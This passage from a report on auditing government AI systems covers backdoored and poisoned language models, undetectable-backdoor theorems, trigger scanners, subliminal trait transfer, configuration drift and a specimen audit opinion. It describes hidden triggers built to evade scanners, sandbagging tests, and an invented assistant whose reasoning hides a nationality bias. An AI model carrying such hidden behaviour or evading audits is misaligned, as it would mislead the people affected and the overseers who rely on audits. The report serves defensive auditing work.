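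It is unclear whether the number stays constant for much larger models or for behaviour more useful to an attacker than producing gibberish. But the result also matters to countries that train models on their own text. In Amália's text from the Portuguese web archive, 250 documents as long as those in the experiment would make up about 0.007% of the tokens, and anyone whose pages the archive saved could have written them.

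### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be found by any practical method. Their results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can slightly alter almost any input to get the category they want.

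The black-box result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on this. Take any classifier $f$. A malicious developer can build a backdoored version $\tilde f$ such that, for every efficient auditor $A$ who can only submit inputs to the two models and see their outputs,

$$\Pr\left[A\text{ finds an }x\text{ with }f(x)\neq\tilde f(x)\right]\le\text{negl}(\lambda)$$

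Here $\lambda$ measures the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $\lambda$. "Efficient" means that the auditor's computing time grows no faster than some power of $\lambda$. The construction adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the fine detail of the input. Finding a triggering input without the key would require forging a signature. The result gives no protection against an auditor who opens the model and sees the part that checks signatures.

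The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, in which the developer draws a layer of random numbers, leaves it unchanged and trains only the weights on top. A malicious developer draws that layer from a secretly skewed distribution and then trains honestly. Even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data,

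$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{clean})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{backdoored})=1]\right|\le\text{negl}(\lambda)$$

where an output of 1 means that the auditor calls the model backdoored. The proof assumes that a problem known as continuous learning with errors is hard, which in turn follows from the hardness of certain problems about lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

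The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. The white-box proof requires a random layer that training doesn't change, but developers train every layer of a language model. The theorem also shows only that a skilled attacker can build a certain kind of backdoor, and backdoors planted by other means may not be as hard to detect. For instance, a model that learned its trigger from poisoned documents may have memorised some of them.

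Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) narrowed this gap by extending undetectable backdoors to general neural networks and language models, but their method works only if the developer first applies a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation to the network. Nobody can yet do this efficiently enough for practical use, and a model that ran as an obfuscated circuit would look nothing like the standard architectures that governments download. If the theorem's cryptographic assumptions hold, auditors will never have a scanner that is guaranteed to work on every possible model.

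### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the theorem's authors later showed, with other colleagues, that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function of the input. The defender wants the answer for $x$, which may contain a trigger. She picks a random $r$, asks the model about $x+r$ and about $r$, and subtracts:

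$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

Each query looks random by itself, so the trigger never reaches the model intact. She repeats this with other values of $r$ and combines the results, in case the model answered a few queries wrongly. The method needs only black-box access to the model, but the proof requires the true answers to have a simple mathematical structure.

Language does not have such a structure, and neither do the rules for a housing supplement, with their thresholds and exceptions. The agency could borrow the idea by having an unrelated model reword every enquiry before it reaches the assistant. This would probably remove a trigger that is an exact string of characters, but it wouldn't affect one based on the subject of the enquiry. The rewording might also leave out the new income that the answer depends on.

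Other researchers are studying backdoor removal in language models directly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant her own backdoor and use the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove both.

### Scanners for open weights

An auditor with the weights can also search for the trigger. Microsoft researchers published a scanner for this in 2026, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), the scanner gets the suspect model to leak poisoned training examples that it has memorised, then looks for signs of a trigger in the model's output probabilities and attention. The auditor doesn't have to know the trigger or what it does. But the scanner can fail if the model hasn't memorised those examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on a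 model they had trained to have a backdoor, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

Their own method needs no memorised examples. The auditor takes a second model that she believes to be clean, and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. She then runs other prompts through both models and adds up the differences over all layers $\ell$:

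$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert$$

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy didn't learn. Prompts that resemble the trigger also tend to score high, and they can lead the auditor to the trigger's subject even if she never finds the trigger itself.

To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score. They measured success by nDCG, which is higher when the most relevant groups are near the top and equals 1 for the best possible order. The table compares their rankings with random ones.

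| Hidden behaviour | Random order | Ranked by score |
|---|---|---|
| A Llama 2 model answers harmful requests when it sees a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| A Qwen model favours redistribution when someone claiming a federal job asks for a policy position | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5's own political censorship | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| A copy of the sleeper agent reacts to a marker word | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The third row is the most useful to governments because nobody planted that behaviour for an experiment. The behaviour in the second row is close to what a minister might fear, a slant that only officials see.

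These figures are not detection rates, because the method produces a ranking even for a clean model. Someone has to look at the top groups and decide whether anything is wrong, so false alarms will depend on that person's judgment. The researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, which they thought any large collection of prompts would contain. If an auditor's prompts include nothing close to the trigger, she will see no sign of it. The assistant's own base may contain the same backdoor, so she also needs a clean model with a different origin, which the method allows.

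Triggers vary in how hard they are to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour in the models it tested, and that the trigger's position made little difference, so an auditor may not need the exact string. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that are harder to find. Some need several separate triggers at once, which makes accidental discovery much less likely. Others respond to a topic or a style of writing, and a scanner that reconstructs a fixed phrase would presumably have trouble detecting a style.

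Once an auditor has found a trigger, inspecting the model's internals becomes much easier. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German on a fixed trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so a contractor who disabled them could leave the behaviour in place.

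### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues passed misalignment from one model to another through sequences of numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. In a harmless version of the experiment, they told the first model that it loved owls. A second model, trained on numbers the first model generated, named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models.

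A short calculation shows why the base matters. Suppose two models start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and training has moved the first, the teacher, to $\theta_0+\varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is small. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the output. The teacher's output then differs from the original by about $\varepsilon Jd$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights change by

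$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Jd,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves at least partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about. This calculation doesn't apply if the student starts from different weights. The proof covers one small step, and the experiments suggest the effect continues over ordinary fine-tuning.

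Subliminal learning is probably not a serious risk for Jupiter-N, because Qwen wrote its Welsh conversations and its base is a different model, Nemotron. Jupiter-N could still learn views stated openly in Qwen's text. The risk would be higher if the benefits contractor had downloaded a stranger's fine-tuned version of the assistant's base and used it to write thousands of sample letters. The auditor should also run her tests for hidden behaviour on any model that wrote training data and shares a base with the assistant.

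## Tying the audit to the running system and writing the opinion

The auditor ran most of her tests on the checkpoint that the contractor delivered, but the public uses a service built around it. The agency's software adds standing instructions to every enquiry, looks up passages of benefits law and filters the answers. Someone can alter any of these without changing the weights.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this problem configuration drift. Their proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable closed models lists a dozen parts of a system that can change risk while the checkpoint stays the same. For example, a company might send some users to a different model at certain times of day. The effects can be large, as when turning on written reasoning made Jupiter-N much better at following several instructions at once.

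### Same model, different answers

An agency may compress the weights to save money. A model with nine billion weights takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. In the simplest method, the software picks a step size $s$ for a block of weights and rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest step:

$$\hat w=s\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

Rounding a model's weights to compress it moves each weight by at most half a rounding step, but it changes billions of them at once. The Chinese political slant that Perplexity had trained out of a DeepSeek model came back in a rounded copy. Agencies will often be tempted to compress their models. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, describes a British department that ran open models inside its own network for 15 trial users. Cost was one of its biggest challenges,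 and the team was testing larger models on smaller machines.

Standing instructions can change what an auditor can see as well as what the model answers. For example, an instruction to focus on the relevant facts can make the influence of an irrelevant one harder to spot in the model's written reasoning without removing that influence.

The documents the benefits assistant looks up can go out of date. Lu and colleagues describe this kind of lookup, retrieval-augmented generation, as a common way for governments to combine a purchased model with private files. SkillsFuture Singapore, a state training agency, uses it to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. If parliament raises the housing supplement's income limit from 1,800 to 2,000 and nobody updates the assistant's documents, the assistant will wrongly refuse everyone who earns between the two figures, even though neither its weights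 nor its software has changed.

Mistakes can do more harm when an assistant is connected to tools. An assistant that can edit case files can mistakenly stop a payment as well as mislead the person asking, and an audit of its answers wouldn't cover the stopped payment.

Updates can replace the weights entirely. An agency that pays per request may not know when this happens, because the supplier controls the model. Lu and colleagues note that a dedicated copy provides a more stable version.

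The enquiries can change too. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 2% of enquiries from temporary permit holders and 0.05% of all others. If permit holders send 2% of enquiries, the overall error rate is 0.089%, which meets a limit of one in 1,000. If a new visa scheme raises their share to 10%, the rate becomes

$$0.10\times 2\%+0.90\times 0.05\%=0.245\%$$

and the number of wrong answers rises from 178 to 490 a month.

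### Matching the audited model to the live one

The most precise check on a file is its cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the file's contents. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The auditor computes the hash of every file she tested, including the tokenizer, any separate LoRA correction, the instructions and the documents. She lists the hashes in a configuration record, along with settings such as how randomly the software picks tokens. The agency's operators can then hash the files on the live servers and compare the results with the record.

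An operator could still hash one file and run another. A national auditor with the right to enter the agency's premises can make this harder by arriving unannounced and hashing the files on the live servers herself.

A more technical solution is attested hardware, in which the manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When the server starts, the processor records hashes of the software it loads, and that software records hashes of the weights. The processor signs the record with its key, and the auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with her own. She then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the operator, and for most countries the manufacturer will be another foreign company. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for their highest level of audit, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. They mention that Anthropic and the UK AI Security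 Institute tried a related technique, running evaluations inside protected areas of NVIDIA processors, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

If the auditor can't reach the servers, she can compare outputs. Suppose she puts 1,000 saved enquiries through the audited copy twice, and the advice differs in 20 cases because the software picks tokens at random. She then sends the same enquiries to the live service, and 50 of its answers differ from those in a fresh run of the audited copy. If nothing had changed, that many differences would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, so she should ask the agency what it altered.

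Comparing outputs detects broad changes well but can miss narrow ones. Her test has a 37% chance of missing a change that affects one enquiry in 1,000, and it would almost certainly miss a new backdoor, so she should use hashes wherever she can get them.

### When to audit again

Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has yet agreed on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new certificate. They propose that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, and that auditors check different parts at different frequencies, from continuous monitoring of a service's behaviour to a yearly review of how the organisation is run. They also warn against overreacting to small changes. If minor corrections to the instructions, such as fixing a spelling mistake, required a full audit, the agency would stop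 making them.

For the benefits assistant, the auditor could set these rules:

| Change | How she detects it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | Hash of every weight file | A new audit, including the comparison with the base model |
| Compression of the same weights | Hash of every weight file | All behavioural tests again, in every language |
| New instructions or filters | Hashes and the configuration record | Paired tests and a new random sample |
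| New or amended documents | Dated versions, with the passages used saved beside each answer | Tests of every question that depends on them |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Configuration record and log of tool use | A new audit if the tool can change records or reveal personal data |
| A different mix of enquiries | Monthly counts by benefit and group | A new sample if any group has grown sharply |

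### Safeguards that work without understanding the model

Some protections, such as a good log, do not depend on anyone knowing why the model answers as it does. The log lets an official reconstruct a case months later. For each enquiry, it should contain the text, the answer, the written reasoning, the passages retrieved, any use of tools, the time and the hashes of the running version. It has to include the answer because running the enquiry again may produce a different one. If every answer carries a reference number, the man whose hours were cut can quote it when he complains.

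The agency can also make it obvious if someone edits the log later. Each new entry $e_t$ gets a code computed from that entry and the previous code:

$$c_t=H(c_{t-1},e_t)$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Altering an old entry changes every code after it. If the agency sends the latest code to parliament's auditors each night, nobody can quietly rewrite the log up to that point.

Human review is the safeguard governments mention most readily, but its value depends on whether reviewers notice mistakes. The EU's AI Act warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Recent experiments with people reviewing AI models, rather than benefits decisions, had mixed results. One researcher identified every overt saboteur, but the auditors in the sandbagging test wrongly flagged every fault-free model.

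Governments do not seem to be collecting better evidence. In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), 12 national audit offices compared their governments' readiness for AI, but none of its 92 questions covered how often officials catch a system's errors. Six offices described how their governments handle risks such as bias, and only one of them mentioned explicit human oversight.

The agency therefore has to measure how well its own officials catch the assistant's errors. Suppose the auditor plants 60 wrong refusals among the assistant's answers. Supervisors who see each answer and then approve or correct it might catch 45, while officials who decide each case before seeing the answer might catch all 60. A difference like this would be a good reason to have supervisors decide first too.

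Even excellent reviewers can correct only the mistakes that reach them. If the assistant wrongly turns away 200 people a month, 40% of them apply anyway and officials catch 75% of the errors, the number corrected is

$$200\times 0.40\times 0.75=60$$

and the other 140 people lose out. Persuading more people to apply could help as much as training the reviewers.

Appeals have a similar weakness. Advice from a chat window is usually not a formal decision, so the ordinary right of appeal may not cover it. The agency should offer a separate review, and it should not treat a lack of complaints as proof of quality. Only 14% of the countries that answered EUROSAI's question on litigation reported any over AI, which could mean there were few errors or that few people knew a machine had made one.

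When a review finds an error, the agency has to look for other people it affected. If the assistant used a man's old income, for example, the agency can search the log for everyone who gave two incomes, check the answers they received and write to those the assistant misled. The agency should also report the incident to the auditor and the contractor within a fixed time.

Finally, the agency needs a rule for switching the assistant off, written before anyone has a reason to argue about it. Officials could mark 500 randomly chosen answers a week, which takes about 83 hours at ten minutes each, and suspend the service if they find four or more errors. If the true error rate were 0.1%, they would find that many by chance about once in eleven years. If it were 1%, they would find that many in 73% of weeks. Suspension is only realistic if the agency keeps an earlier audited version or enough staff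 to answer the phones. Otherwise, it may feel obliged to keep a faulty assistant running.

### When the state audits its own model

A government can fund, own and use a model, then choose who audits it. Lu and colleagues list several ways to organise a national project, including a ministry, a publicly funded research institute and a state-owned company. In each case, a bad audit result could embarrass the people who pay the developers. Singapore's government, for instance, funds the SEA-LION family of models, and its regulators launched the AI Verify testing scheme. Outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable result under such an arrangement, even if nobody has distorted it.

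Supreme audit institutions, the national offices that check how governments spend public money, are the obvious candidates to lead because they already examine ministries and publish what they find. But their standards were developed without AI in mind, as Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) point out in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*. The Dutch Court of Audit has gone further than most, using its own framework to audit government algorithms. The framework covers governance, model and data, privacy, general IT controls and ethics. Brand and colleagues think it should treat bias separately from the other questions about the model and its data.

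In EUROSAI's comparison, which the participating audit offices carried out between May 2024 and December 2025, seven of the nine countries that answered were developing language models or similar tools in their own language, and five of the nine relied on an outside provider. Only two required developers to test for bias before deployment. Seven reported that AI had made government more productive, yet five had no mechanism for evaluating their AI projects. All nine reported a shortage of AI experts in industry, so audit offices will have to compete for the same few people.

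So few countries answered that a single country's answer changes these figures by 11 percentage points. The offices asked about policies and plans and did not test any models. Still, Estonia's contribution shows that an audit office may struggle even to find out what it should audit. A ministry's list contained 130 public-sector AI systems, but experts believed that many were not AI. The organisations that answered the audit office's survey had created about 30 systems, most of which were still in testing.

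AI security institutes have more of the technical skill. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that companies fixed before release. But the institutes are part of government, sometimes within a ministry that also promotes the national AI industry. Much of their published work is on dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks, which does not prepare them well to judge a model's advice on a housing supplement.

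Private auditors can hire specialists faster, but they usually depend on the organisation they audit for access and payment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that payment never depend on the result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that staff wait before moving between auditor and company. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audits AI for ten agencies of one government could stay under this limit for each agency and still depend on that government for its income.

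The supreme audit institution should probably lead the audit of the benefits assistant and sign the opinion, with money from parliament. It could borrow engineers from the security institute and hire a private firm for the tests it can't run. A second team should repeat part of the work, because differing conclusions from the same evidence would reveal a problem that a single team could not.

### Four levels of assurance

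An opinion should also state how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates that they describe as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; inputs, outputs and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
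| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial internal access, sampled records and staff interviews | Faults in unsampled areas, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and staff | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

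The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business if governments followed its advice.

The levels do not fit an adapted open-weight model neatly. The benefits agency's auditor has access to the weights, which the scheme reserves for AAL-3. But she can't interview the foreign developer's staff or inspect its records, so her audit of the developer's practices doesn't even reach AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues say that only part of their framework applies to open weights, and that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model has had its own audit.

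At $10 a processor-hour, fine-tuning Jupiter-N would have cost $740, and even the cheapest audit in the table would cost about 400 times as much. Small countries may be able to afford a national model long before they can afford to audit it. However, an audit should cost less than these estimates if the auditor already has the weights and examines only one service.

### A specimen opinion

Here is how the auditor might report on the invented assistant, using the invented results so far and a few more:

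> I examined the benefits assistant as the public used it in September. The annex lists its weights, instructions, documents and tools, with their hashes. For housing-supplement enquiries in the national language that mention neither nationality nor residence status, fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong about eligibility (no errors in 4,000 random answers) and fewer than 1 in 200 is in the wrong language (9 in 4,000), with 95% confidence in each limit. The assistant does not treat nationalities equally. In 1,000 paired enquiries, foreign nationals received worse advice 31 times and citizens 9 times. Supervisors caught 45 of 60 wrong refusals, which does not support the claim that they catch nine in ten. I cannot say that the model has no hidden objective. I found none, but my methods found only 24 of 30 faults planted in test copies. I had the weights, the contractor's records and the live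 service, but not the foreign developer's training data or access to its staff. My assurance is moderate for the agency and contractor, and I give none for the developer's practices. This opinion applies only while officials answer enquiries that mention nationality or residence status, and every refusal includes a link to apply anyway. It expires on 31 March, or sooner if anything in the annex changes without my written agreement or if a weekly check of 500 answers finds four errors.

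The sample of 4,000 is larger than the minimum for this error limit, to allow for errors that the officials marking the answers may have missed.

### The same evidence, badly worded

A less careful auditor could turn the same results into a much more reassuring opinion. The table marks where each sentence goes too far.

| Sentence | Exceeds the evidence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We had complete access to the model." | Yes | The auditor had the weights but not the foreign developer's training data. |
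| "We found no errors of eligibility in 4,000 answers." | No | This is true, but it should say which enquiries the sample covered. |
| "The assistant is therefore fully accurate." | Yes | The sample allows an error rate of almost 1 in 1,000, or nearly 200 wrong answers a month if every enquiry were of this kind. |
| "It treats all applicants fairly." | Yes | The paired test found the opposite. |
| "Its written reasoning shows how it reaches each answer." | Yes | The reasoning left out nationality in 34 of the 40 pairs where the advice changed. |
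| "Inspection of its internals confirmed that it has no hidden objective." | Yes | The auditor's methods missed 6 of 30 planted faults. |
| "Officials review every claim, so they will correct any mistake." | Yes | Supervisors missed 15 of 60 planted errors, and people who never apply do not reach them. |
| "The assistant is safe for use across government." | Yes | The auditor examined one service, one benefit and one language. |

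The bad opinion also has no expiry date, so a minister could still quote it after the contractor had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company may publish a summary of its audit if the auditor confirms the summary is fair. The benefits agency has less to keep secret than a company and could publish the whole opinion. It should withhold only the test questions, so that the contractor can't train the next version to pass them.
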